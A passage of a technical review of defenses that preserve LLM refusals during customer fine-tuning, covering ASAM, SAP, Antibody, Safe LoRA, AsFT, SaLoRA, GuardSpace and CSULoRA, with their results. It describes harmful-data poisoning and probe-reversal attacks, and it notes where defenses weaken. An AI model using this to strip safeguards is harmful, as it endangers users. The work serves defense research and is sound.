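In a customer's fine-tuning job, $L$ is the customer's loss, so SAM flattens that loss and can leave the safety loss as sharp as before.

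Suppose that refusals in the two-weight example depend only on $x$, and that $x$ is 1 in the aligned model. Training on the customer's loss moves $x$ toward 0. The gradient is 1 in ordinary training and 1.005 in SAM, so SAM moves $x$ away from its aligned value slightly faster, and nothing in the calculation measures the effect on refusals.

Vaccine solves a similar maximization problem, but it uses the safety loss and runs before any customer data arrive. SAM on customer data can protect refusals only indirectly. It might do so if the customer loss and the safety loss are sharp in the same directions, or if it changes the model less than ordinary training does.

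### Testing ASAM on harmless data

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 to 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. They compared ordinary training of all the weights, the same with ASAM, and LoRA at rank 32. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, the set of harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues assembled, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each cell gives the ASR and then the MMLU accuracy, both in percent:

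| Training | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 / 68.6 | 6.2 / 68.6 | 7.3 / 74.3 | 7.3 / 74.3 |
| All weights | 75.4 / 55.0 | 71.2 / 28.0 | 63.6 / 69.7 | 57.9 / 50.6 |
| All weights, with ASAM | 63.3 / 59.6 | 68.5 / 35.9 | 32.7 / 73.3 | 60.3 / 61.9 |
| LoRA | 2.4 / 68.2 | 44.8 / 65.3 | 4.5 / 74.2 | 9.1 / 71.7 |

With 100 examples, ASAM prevented about a sixth of the rise in ASR on Llama and more than half of it on Qwen. With 5,000 examples, it made almost no difference on Llama, and ASR on Qwen was slightly higher with it than without it. LoRA did far better in every column, although it also protected Llama less as the data grew.

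Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment after giving both models extra safety training with either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The resulting models all started with an ASR of 0. ASAM gave a lower ASR than ordinary training in all eight comparisons. The largest gap was on Qwen with 256 safety examples, where fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR to 72.4 without ASAM and 18.7 with it. ASAM's benefit does not always vanish with 5,000 fine-tuning examples. On Qwen with 10,000 safety examples, the ASR was still 34.2 with ASAM and 57.6 without it.

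The runs differ in batch size and learning rate as well as method. Full training with ASAM and ordinary full training both used a learning rate of 0.00005, but ASAM used batches of 10 examples instead of 20. All jobs ran for five epochs, so with 100 examples ASAM took 50 steps and ordinary training took 25. LoRA used a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 32, and took about 20 steps. The results are averages over only two random seeds, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

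The MMLU results are a more serious problem. Llama scored 28.0% after ordinary training on 5,000 examples, when guessing among four answers gives 25%, so no customer would want that model. ASAM also preserved more of the MMLU score, so it may have made a destructive training run milder without having any particular effect on refusals. Lowering the learning rate would do that without extra computation. Kim and colleagues had already found that, with Llama-2, the ASR was high throughout training at the learning rate Guo and colleagues used. Guo and colleagues did not test ASAM at a lower rate or combine it with LoRA, as a hosted service most likely would.

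It is also unclear how ASAM was applied, because the only description gives a radius of 0.05 "applied at the beginning." This could mean the beginning of each step, as is usual, or the beginning of the whole run. If ASAM was active only early in training, most of a job with 5,000 examples was ordinary training, which could explain the weaker protection there. A radius of 0.05 may also have been too small to have much effect, because ASAM makes the disturbance smaller when the weights are smaller. The experiment therefore gives little reason to adopt ASAM for customer jobs, but it does not rule out a version with better settings.

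### Sharpness in the last layers

Guo and colleagues explain their results with a theory about where refusals are fragile. They took 100 harmful prompts and computed, for each weight matrix, the gradients $g_i$ of the log-probability of a refusal. From these they formed the Fisher matrix

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top$$

and used its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, as the sharpness. Near the aligned model, moving the weights a distance $a$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes the answers to harmful prompts by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda a^2$. If the sharpness increases tenfold, the same movement does ten times the damage.

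Before extra safety training, the top direction held 49% of the model's measured sharpness for refusals, but only 27% for SciQ, a set of science questions. Safety training then cut the sharpness for refusals about 100-fold in most layers. Further training on 100 harmless examples lowered it again in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions in the same matrix. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests after customer training, but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal.

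The lost refusals could have caused the rise in sharpness, instead of resulting from it. Gradients are larger for less probable targets, so a model that has stopped refusing will tend to look sharper on refusals, whatever made it stop. This does not explain why the rise was confined to the last layers, so the location may still be informative. The published sharpness measurements cover ordinary training, not the ASAM and LoRA runs, so the claim that these two methods work by reducing sharpness in the last layers is untested.

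Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the activation after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal over compliance, but this was almost inevitable because that activation determines the first token. The more informative findings are that copies at earlier layers restored less, and that signs of refusal still grew stronger through the middle layers of the fine-tuned model.

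Safety was also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0 after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Without further training, forcing answers to open with a refusal phrase cut the ASR from 59.6 to 2.1 in the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples and from 85.7 to 34.9 in the version with 256. A provider could add such a repair to the end of every job. But Guo and colleagues repaired only models trained on harmless data, and the repair did not undo the general damage. After full training on 5,000 examples, it left MMLU accuracy for the two Llama versions near 30% and cut one version's accuracy on yes/no reading questions by 10.6 points.

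### Choosing examples with little gradient conflict

Other researchers attribute the drop in refusals to gradient conflict, in which a training step that lowers the loss on the customer's data raises the safety loss. If a few conflicting examples caused most of the damage, a provider could leave them out and would have less need to change the training algorithm.

Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient from openly harmful data, then training Llama on the 100 that matched least. The ASR was 52.7, compared with 66.7 using the ranking method from *Benign Samples Matter!* and 76.2 for 100 random examples. On the version with 10,000 safety examples, the *Benign Samples Matter!* method's low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones, with an ASR of 70.6 against 63.4.

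Removing the most conflicting examples is therefore not enough to protect refusals. Guo and colleagues also say the result rules out gradient conflict as the primary cause. But the lowest-ranked examples may still conflict somewhat with safety, and a ranking made before training can't capture conflicts that appear once the weights have changed. So the experiment is weak evidence about gradient projection, which checks for conflict at every step.

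### Safety-aware probing

To protect refusals directly, the disturbance has to depend on safety data. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAP, which keeps SAM's pattern of a temporary disturbance followed by an update but uses harmful requests to help choose the disturbance. SAP disturbs the activations instead of the weights.

The provider needs a small set of harmful requests, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. Wu and colleagues used 50. They define a contrastive safety loss, the loss on the safe answers minus the loss on the harmful answers:

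$$L_{\text{con}}(w) = L(w; \text{safe}) - L(w; \text{harmful}).$$

A lower value means the model favors the safe answers more strongly. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of $L_{\text{con}}$. Moving the weights along it makes the model more harmful, so $\Delta = \gamma \nabla L_{\text{con}}(w)$ is a small trial step toward harm.
2. Add a vector $v$, called a probe, to the activations in layers 11 to 20. It starts at zero.
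3. Measure how much the trial step would raise the customer's loss, $G(v) = L_{\text{cust}}(w + \Delta, v) - L_{\text{cust}}(w, v)$, and set $v = \beta \nabla_v G$ to increase this gap.
4. With the probe in place, compute the gradient of the customer's loss with respect to the weights and take an ordinary training step, $w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla_w L_{\text{cust}}(w, v)$.

The software discards the probe after each step, so the finished model does not contain it. The defaults were $\gamma = 0.00002$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$.

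Increasing the gap $G$ helps because $G$ is about $\gamma\,\nabla_w L_{\text{cust}} \cdot \nabla_w L_{\text{con}}$ for a small trial step. The training step in the fourth part changes $L_{\text{con}}$ by about $-\alpha$ times the same product, so with a larger gap the step harms safety less, or even improves it.

In the two-weight example, suppose the customer's gradient is (1, 10) and the contrastive gradient is (−2, 0), so that lowering $x$ makes the model more harmful. Their dot product is −2, and a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises $L_{\text{con}}$ by 0.02. If the probe changes the customer's gradient to (0.4, 10), the dot product is −0.8 and $L_{\text{con}}$ rises by only 0.008. Learning along $y$ continues as before. In practice, the rise follows the dot product less closely because Wu and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each step.

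They also checked that the conflict exists. When they trained Llama-2 on Alpaca, the direction that lowered the customer's loss and the direction that made the model more harmful had a cosine similarity above 0.3 in many layers. A value of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

### SAP's results

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 Alpaca examples with rank-8 LoRA. They computed the harmful score on 1,000 requests, half from BeaverTails and half from AdvBench, a similar collection. The average score over the three models was 32.5 before training, 37.4 after ordinary training and 23.1 after SAP. It was 25.9 after Lisa and 26.2 after SafeInstr, which mixes refusals into the customer's file. The models trained with SAP gave answers about as close to the reference answers as those trained the ordinary way.

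Models trained with SAP also gave fewer unsafe answers than models trained the ordinary way when the researchers trained all the weights of Qwen3-0.6B (25.5% against 39.8%) and when they used LoRA on Llama-2-13B (22.1% against 34.4%). About a quarter of the answers to harmful requests were still unsafe with SAP, partly because the models were not very safe to begin with.

The researchers then replaced part of the Alpaca data with harmful examples. These are the harmful scores for Llama-2, which started at 30.9:

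| Method | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.4 | 43.8 | 47.4 |
| Lisa | 32.8 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| SafeInstr | 27.7 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| SAP | 25.5 | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| SAP with Lisa | 21.1 | 23.8 | 25.5 |

SAP kept the score below its starting value at every poison ratio, though the score was still above the 22.6 that SAP reached on clean data. Combining SAP with Lisa lowered the score further, so Lisa's training on refusals still helps when combined with SAP.

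The extra calculations made each step take about 2.5 times as long on average. On Llama-2-7B, a step took 1.09 seconds instead of 0.38. Memory use hardly changed. Wu and colleagues argue that the extra time is worthwhile because SAP did better in five epochs than the other methods did in 15, which took about as long. But this comparison gives SAP an advantage on safety, because more epochs on customer data usually weaken refusals further, leaving the other methods with more damage to prevent.

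In another test, SAP slowed the rise in the harmful score when the finished model was trained again on harmful data, most clearly in the first eight steps. After 100 steps, the score was only about 5% lower than for a model without SAP.

A second attack reversed the sign of the probe to steer training toward harm. A SAP model's score rose from below 24 to only 27.6 in ten epochs, while an ordinary model's score reached about 60 by the fifth. But this attack trained on Alpaca. Someone who held the weights could use harmful examples instead, as in the previous test, where SAP's advantage was much smaller. A customer of a hosted service could try something similar by submitting a second job that starts from the finished model, but the provider could run SAP on that job too.

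### Perturbation or safety signal

SAP adds a disturbance and information from safety data to ordinary training, and its lower harmful scores could come mainly from the information. SAP left the models safer than they were before customer training, which a method that only prevented damage would not do. Lisa and SafeInstr, which also show the model safety data, brought the average harmful score below its starting value too.

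The SafeInstr result suggests how much safety data can achieve without a probe. SafeInstr lowered the average harmful score by 11.2 points compared with ordinary training, more than three-quarters of SAP's 14.4-point reduction. The comparison is rough, because SafeInstr used different safety examples and did not contrast them with harmful answers. Giving SAP more safety data, by merging three sets of 50 requests, also cut its average harmful score by about 1.5 points.

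The choice of layers where SAP adds the probe mattered less. With the default probe strength, the harmful score on Llama-2 was 22.7 for layers 1 to 10, 22.6 for layers 11 to 20, 24.0 for layers 21 to 30 and 22.9 for all layers. At the two other strengths tested, layers 11 to 20 beat the next-best block of ten by about two points.

In SAP, the safety data affect the weights only through the probe, so changing the probe's strength changes the influence of both. Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. One would use a probe of the same size that ignores the safety data, either random or chosen by SAM's rule. If harmful scores still fell, the disturbance itself would explain some of the reduction. The other would remove the probe and add $L_{\text{con}}$, computed on the same 50 requests, to the customer's loss as a penalty. Until someone runs such tests, a provider cannot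 tell whether SAP is worth the extra computation compared with a simpler use of the same data.

### Antibody

Antibody, which Nguyen and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, instead flattens the loss on harmful answers during alignment, before the customer's fine-tuning job. During that job, it reduces the influence of suspicious examples.

SAM looks for the highest loss nearby. Antibody looks for the lowest harmful loss nearby, because harmful fine-tuning moves the weights toward it. With $h(w)$ for the loss on harmful answers, the sharpness is

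$$S(w) = h(w) - \min_{\|w' - w\| \le \rho} h(w').$$

If $S$ is small, no short move makes harmful answers much more likely. Training also minimizes the ordinary safety loss, which keeps $h$ itself high. The goal, according to Nguyen and colleagues' conference slides, is a model that needs more training steps to become harmful.

In practice the software estimates the minimum with one gradient step of length $\rho$. This makes $S$ the same quantity that Booster penalizes. The difference is in the strength of the penalty, which Booster fixes and Antibody recalculates at every step. Write $g_a$ for the gradient of the safety loss and $g_s$ for the gradient of $S$. Antibody moves the weights against $g_a + \lambda g_s$, and with its default settings

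$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; 5 - \frac{g_s \cdot g_a}{\|g_s\|^2}\right).$$

If $g_s$ is (1, 0) and $g_a$ is (2, 3), safety training already reduces sharpness somewhat, so $\lambda$ is 3 and the combined gradient is (5, 3). If $g_a$ is (−2, 3), safety training works against flatness, so $\lambda$ rises to 7 and the combined gradient is again (5, 3). The rule guarantees a minimum of progress toward flatness in each step.

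The alignment stage also includes a loss term that prepares the model for the customer's fine-tuning. The software simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to keep giving generic refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill your request."

### Weighting the customer's examples

During the customer's job, Antibody compares how likely the model is to give the customer's answer $a_i$ with how likely it is to give a generic refusal $a_{\text{ref}}$:

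$$s_i = \log\frac{p(a_i \mid u_i)}{p(a_{\text{ref}} \mid u_i)}.$$

An aligned model should prefer the refusal when the request is harmful, so harmful examples get low scores. The software gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its score, and the weights in each batch add up to 1. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −2, the weights would be 0.982 and 0.018. The software recalculates the weights at every step.

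Because the weights add up to 1, they can only shift influence from one example to another. In a batch where every example is harmful, the weighted update can be as large as an ordinary one. Nguyen and colleagues tested poison ratios only up to 25%, and even at that ratio nearly every batch of 16 contains harmless examples. The weights also offer little protection against the "obedient agent" attack, which uses innocuous requests that an aligned model would not normally refuse.

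Answer length may matter too. The probability of a whole answer falls with every added token, so the formula gives long answers lower scores than short ones unless the software corrects for length. This issue does not arise in the theoretical analysis, which assumes that all answers are about equally long.

### Antibody's results

In the default test, Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them from GSM8K, the set of math problems, and 20% harmful. They added the parts of the method one at a time:

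| Method | Harmful score | Math accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training at both stages | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Flatter harmful loss during alignment | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| The same, plus weighted customer examples | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| The same, plus the refusal term (full Antibody) | 1.2 | 15.1 |

Flattening accounts for a little under half of the total reduction, and the rest came after adding the weights and the refusal term. The table does not show how well the weights would work without the flatter alignment, because the researchers added the parts in a fixed order. In a separate test, they added the refusal term to Booster, which has no weighting. This lowered the harmful score from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 customer examples but raised it from 44.5 to 48.5 with 2,500. The term therefore seems useful mainly when combined with the weights.

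The adjustable penalty contributed little, since holding $\lambda$ constant only raised the full method's harmful score from 1.2 to 2.2. Most of the improvement over Booster thus comes from how the model is trained during the customer's job, and another method can replace that part. Aligning the model with Booster and then training it with Lisa gave a harmful score of 1.3, almost the same as Antibody's, though accuracy was lower at 12.2%. On Gemma-2-9B with the SST2 task, this combination had a harmful score of 4.1, compared with 11.3 for Antibody.

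Antibody's harmful score on the math task stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 as the poison ratio rose from 0 to 25%. It did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with open-ended answers, where it scored 24.2, compared with 11.4 for Lisa and 39.5 for ordinary training. The AlpacaEval jobs ran for 100 epochs instead of 20, which may explain some of the damage. The weights may also work less well on long, obliging answers, which look more like compliance with a harmful request than a math solution does. The researchers ran this test only once, so it needs repeating, but many customers' data are more like AlpacaEval than like math problems.

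Nguyen and colleagues found that the harmful datasets in previous work, including the Booster experiments, shared examples between alignment, customer training and testing. Earlier harmful scores may therefore make defenses look better at handling unfamiliar requests than they are. For their own evaluation, they built three sets with no overlap.

Antibody kept harmful scores below 10 in jobs of up to 100 epochs on the math data. Its protection weakened noticeably when the learning rate reached 0.0001, ten times the default, so a provider that uses it should not let customers set the rate freely. Antibody also increased alignment time from 1.00 to 5.81 hours and the time for each customer job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours.

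## Projecting LoRA updates with a safety subspace

A provider that wants to block only the damaging part of a customer's update has to know which directions in weight space the model's refusals depend on. Several methods estimate these directions, called the safety subspace, and use them to split the LoRA update into two parts.

The methods in this section use a projection, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace and drops the rest. For example, projecting (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis gives (3, 0). If the columns of a matrix $U$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the projection onto the subspace they span is $P = UU^\top$, and $I - UU^\top$ keeps the part that $P$ drops. Applying $P$ a second time changes nothing, so $P^2 = P$, and a projected vector is never longer than the original.

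Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA suppress the parts of an update that fall outside the directions in which alignment moved the model. SaLoRA and GuardSpace instead suppress the parts that fall within the directions the model uses for harmful prompts. All five act on the update as a whole; methods that project individual gradients are covered later.

### The alignment matrix

Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA all start from the difference between two versions of the same model:

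$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, call $V$ the alignment matrix and compute one for every weight matrix that LoRA changes. For Llama-2, they compute it by subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's. A provider that did its own safety training has both checkpoints, but a company hosting someone else's model may have only the aligned one. Hsu and colleagues also tried replacing the base model with a chat model fine-tuned on a few harmful examples, and got very similar results.

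$V$ contains every change between the two checkpoints, including those from safety training and from instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A direction can therefore be prominent in $V$ because it makes answers better organized, even if it has no effect on refusals.

### Safe LoRA, one matrix at a time

Safe LoRA edits the update after ordinary training has finished. For each weight matrix, with $\Delta W = BA$ for the customer's update, the provider's software does the following:

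1. Compute $C = VV^\top / \|V\|_F$. The Frobenius norm $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
2. Multiply the update by this matrix to get $C\,\Delta W$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the original update and the new one,

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\; C\,\Delta W\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|_F\;\|C\,\Delta W\|_F},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries.

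4. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise leave it alone.

Instead of setting a threshold, the provider can choose the number of matrices to replace and take those with the lowest similarity.

Suppose $V$ is diag(3, 1), the 2 by 2 matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the customer's update is the identity matrix, diag(1, 1). Then $VV^\top$ is diag(9, 1) and $\|V\|_F$ is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.162, so $C$ is diag(2.846, 0.316). Because the update is the identity, $C\,\Delta W$ is also diag(2.846, 0.316). The similarity is

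$$\frac{2.846 + 0.316}{1.414 \times 2.864} \approx 0.78.$$

With a threshold of 0.8, the software replaces the update. With a threshold of 0.7, it keeps the original.

The procedure needs no data or further training. Computing $C$ for one matrix took Hsu and colleagues less than a hundredth of a second, so a provider can try several thresholds on a finished update and test each result.

### Why $C$ is not a projection

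Hsu and colleagues describe multiplication by $C$ as a projection, but $C$ does not equal its own square, as a projection matrix must. In the example, $C^2$ is diag(8.1, 0.1). Multiplying by $C$ also roughly doubles the length of the update, from 1.41 to 2.86.

The exact projection onto the columns of $V$, which Hsu and colleagues give first, is

$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

They adopt $C$ as a faster substitute, because $\hat C$ took about 250 times as long to compute. However, the exact version has a more basic problem than speed. If $V$ is square and has full rank, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others, then $V$ has an inverse and the formula collapses:

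$$\hat C = V\,V^{-1}(V^\top)^{-1}V^\top = I.$$

The columns of a full-rank $V$, such as $V$ = diag(3, 1), span the entire space, so the exact projection returns the customer's update unchanged. The similarity is then 1, and no threshold below 1 has any effect.

The difference between two fully trained checkpoints will usually have full rank, although many of its directions may be very weak. Yet the exact version reduced harm in Hsu and colleagues' comparison. After training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-4 rated the model's average harmfulness at 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.66 for ordinary LoRA and 1.055 for the version with $C$. Either some matrices lacked full rank, or rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular matrix changed the result.

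The size of $V$ also affects the replacement update. If $V$ is diag(0.003, 0.001), a thousandth of its earlier size, the similarity is still 0.78, but the replacement update is now diag(0.0028, 0.0003), which is close to deleting the update. For a square matrix in a real model, the average factor by which $C$ scales a direction equals the root-mean-square change that alignment made to individual weights. The weights are mostly far smaller than 1, so this average must be far below 1. The parts of the update along a few dominant directions in $V$ may survive, but Safe LoRA probably removes most of the update in any matrix where it acts.

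### Safe LoRA's results

Hsu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests from the 11 categories that Qi and colleagues had used. They defined the attack success rate (ASR) as the percentage of answers without a refusal keyword, which was 3.0% before any customer training. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench or, for summaries, with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries.

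| Customer data | ASR, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Usefulness, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8 → 3.0 | MT-Bench 4.54 → 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5 → 8.8 | ROUGE-1 50.7 → 49.8 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries | 9.7 → 3.9 | ROUGE-1 49.6 → 51.0 |
| Alpaca | 86.7 → 6.7 | MT-Bench 5.06 → 5.62 |

For the first row, Hsu and colleagues replaced the update in every matrix. The result was almost identical to the original model, which had the same ASR and an MT-Bench score of 6.31. Deleting the update would have had the same effect, and the customer would have lost nothing because this file contained no legitimate task.

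The second row is a better test. At a threshold of 0.35, the method replaced the update in only 7 of 64 matrices, and the model kept nearly all of its summarizing improvement over a starting ROUGE-1 of 34. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed the update replaced in about 35% of its matrices, and its ASR fell from 20.6 to 10.3. These results suggest that the damage can be concentrated in a minority of matrices, but they do not establish that $V$ contributes anything beyond selecting those matrices. Deleting the update in the same seven matrices would help settle this.

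SafeInstr did about as well on the poisoned summaries by mixing in only ten safety examples, with an ASR of 10.3 on Llama-2 and 8.5 on Llama-3. It failed on Alpaca, where the ASR was 80, but ten safety examples were unlikely to have much effect among about 50,000 customer examples.

### AsFT and the size of the penalty

Safe LoRA waits until training is over, so the customer's task has no chance to adapt to the change. *AsFT* instead adds a penalty to the training loss:

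$$L_{\text{cust}} + \lambda\,\left\|(I - \hat C)\,\Delta W\right\|^2.$$

The penalty applies to weight movement outside the alignment direction but not along it. This choice is based on measurements of how far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe. Llama-2 tolerated about 13 times as much movement along the alignment direction as along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, and Gemma-2 about 67 times as much.

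In the main experiment, the customer's task was to sort news articles by topic, with 1,000 training examples, of which 0 to 20% were poisoned. The average harmful score was 21.5 after ordinary training, 6.8 with Safe LoRA and 4.1 with AsFT. The average accuracies were 83.3%, 81.0% and 83.8%, respectively. On the GSM8K math problems, AsFT's harmful score was higher, at 14.4, but still far below Safe LoRA's 36.0 and the 56.0 of ordinary training. Any $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 worked reasonably well.

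The full-rank problem is more serious for AsFT than for Safe LoRA. AsFT's published formula uses the exact projection, so if $V$ has full rank, the penalty is zero for every update and AsFT becomes ordinary training. The lower harmful scores imply that the software computed something other than the published formula or that the matrices lacked full rank.

If the software used Safe LoRA's $C$, the penalty would be close to a plain penalty on the squared size of the update. For example, with $V$ = diag(0.003, 0.001) and the identity as the update, the AsFT penalty is $1.99\lambda$ and the plain penalty is $2\lambda$. Treating $V$ as one long vector and projecting onto that single direction would give almost the same result. AsFT reports a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 between harmful updates and the alignment direction, so almost all of the update lies outside that direction.

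AsFT might therefore be a fixed-anchor penalty with a well-chosen strength. If so, its results support that simple method, which did poorly in the tests described earlier. The AsFT experiments compare a penalty on movement outside the alignment direction with a penalty on movement along it, and only the former reduced harm. We would expect the same result from a plain distance penalty, since almost none of the update lies along the alignment direction. Penalizing the whole update at the same $\lambda$ would test whether exempting the alignment direction matters.

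The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. AsFT compares 0.0006 with about 0.0085 for random directions and concludes that harmful updates are unusually close to a right angle. But two random directions among 16.8 million weights, the number in one 4096 by 4096 matrix, typically have a cosine of around 0.0002, so the random baseline needs explaining. The paper's table also has no figures for harmless updates, which may be just as close to a right angle.

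AsFT can work without a base checkpoint if the provider trains on harmful data to find a harmful direction and then discourages customer updates along it. This variant lowered the average harmful score across five file sizes from 14.8 to 9.0, while AsFT with the base checkpoint lowered it to 3.2.

### SaLoRA

Because SaLoRA and GuardSpace estimate their subspaces from the aligned model's response to harmful prompts, they need no base checkpoint.

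In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish harmful requests with safe answers from ordinary exchanges. After LoRA training on harmless data, the accuracy of the same probes fell by more than 10% in each layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had lost the internal features that trigger its refusals, and they designed SaLoRA to preserve them.

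The provider runs about 300 harmful prompts and their refusals through the aligned model and records the outputs $WX_h$ of each weight matrix. The leading singular vectors of these outputs, the columns of $U$, are the directions in which the outputs are strongest. SaLoRA then inserts a fixed matrix in front of the trainable ones:

$$W' + (I - UU^\top)\,BA.$$

The update cannot change the layer's output along the columns of $U$, however training on the customer's data changes $A$ and $B$. Li and colleagues used 32 columns, which is less than 1% of the 4,096 output directions in a matrix of a typical 7-billion-weight model. The frozen matrix $W'$ is the original $W$ minus the update's starting value, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

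The fixed matrix makes learning harder, and with LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA did worse on the customer's task than ordinary LoRA. Li and colleagues therefore start $A$ and $B$ from the parts of the original weights that are most active on the customer's data. With this change, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% on eight common-sense reasoning tasks with Llama-2-7B-Chat at rank 16, compared with 59.2% for LoRA.

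After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, 23.7% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful requests were unsafe with ordinary LoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA, according to the moderation model Llama Guard 3. The test requests and those used to build the subspace did not overlap, but both came from AdvBench, so the test is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request. It also doesn't cover fine-tuning on harmful data, since the training data contained none.

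### GuardSpace

SaLoRA limits what can come out of a layer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, limit what the update can respond to. Their method, GuardSpace, puts the projection on the other side of the update:

$$W' + BAP.$$

To find $P$ for each weight matrix, the provider records the inputs $X$ that the matrix receives when the model processes harmful prompts. $P$ projects onto the null space of these inputs, which is the set of directions orthogonal to all of them. For any recorded input $x$, $Px$ is zero, so the update adds nothing to the matrix's output. If every trained layer is constrained this way, each layer passes the same values to the next as it did before fine-tuning, and the model's response to those exact prompts cannot change.

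A small example shows how much depends on the side. Take a layer with $W = I$, a harmful input (1, 0) and the customer's update

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without a constraint, the update changes the layer's output for the harmful input by (1, 3). SaLoRA blocks the direction of the original output, (1, 0), which reduces the change to (0, 3). GuardSpace blocks the input direction, which reduces the change to zero. For a harmless input of (0, 1), GuardSpace leaves the full change of (2, 4), while SaLoRA allows only (0, 4). If a harmless input has a component in the harmful input's direction, as (1, 1) does, both methods remove part of the change the customer wanted.

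The guarantee is exact only for the recorded inputs, so it does not cover the tokens of the model's answer unless the provider recorded those too. Zhang and colleagues define $P$ using directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero, which no recorded input uses. But 520 prompts of eight tokens each give 4,160 inputs, so a layer with 4,096 input directions may have no unused direction left. The software presumably treats very small eigenvalues as zero, in which case the cutoff determines how much the customer can teach the model.

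GuardSpace also chooses the starting values of $A$ and $B$. It splits the original weights into components, ranks the components by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts, then trains the 128 that respond least and freezes the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested GuardSpace on Llama-2-7B-Chat with three tasks and 10% harmful data. The average harmful score was 40.5 for LoRA, 17.6 for Safe LoRA, 8.1 for AsFT and 2.4 for GuardSpace. The model also scored 2.4 before customer training. On math problems with 20% harmful data, GuardSpace stayed at 2.4 while AsFT rose to 20.8. GuardSpace also had the highest average accuracy, but this comparison is probably unfair. The scores for LoRA, Safe LoRA and AsFT exactly match those in the AsFT paper, which used LoRA at rank 8. GuardSpace used rank 128, and a higher-rank update can learn more.

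The comparison of GuardSpace with and without its parts is more useful. These are the results on math problems:

| Version | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Special starting values only | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| Projection only | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Both | 3.6 | 28.0 |

Adding the projection to the special starting values cut the harmful score from 52.0 to 3.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The projection was less effective with few prompts. The harmful score was 24.8 with 120 prompts and between 4 and 6 with more than 220.

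### CSULoRA

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) again uses the alignment matrix and edits the update after training. The paper argues that deleting everything outside the safety subspace also removes some of what the customer wanted the model to learn, so the method shrinks that part of the update instead.

They avoid the full-rank problem by keeping only the leading directions of $V$, enough to account for 95% of its squared singular values. They do this for both the output side and the input side, which gives two projections, $P_L$ and $P_R$. Together these split the customer's update into four blocks. One lies inside both subspaces, two lie inside only one of them, and the last lies outside both. CSULoRA leaves the block inside both untouched and multiplies each of the others by

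$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{in}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}},$$

where $E_b$ is the sum of the squared entries in block $b$, $E_{\text{in}}$ is the same sum for the block inside both subspaces, and $E_{\text{total}}$ covers the whole update. These factors solve a small optimization problem, in which the new update should stay close to the old one while a penalty discourages the outer blocks.

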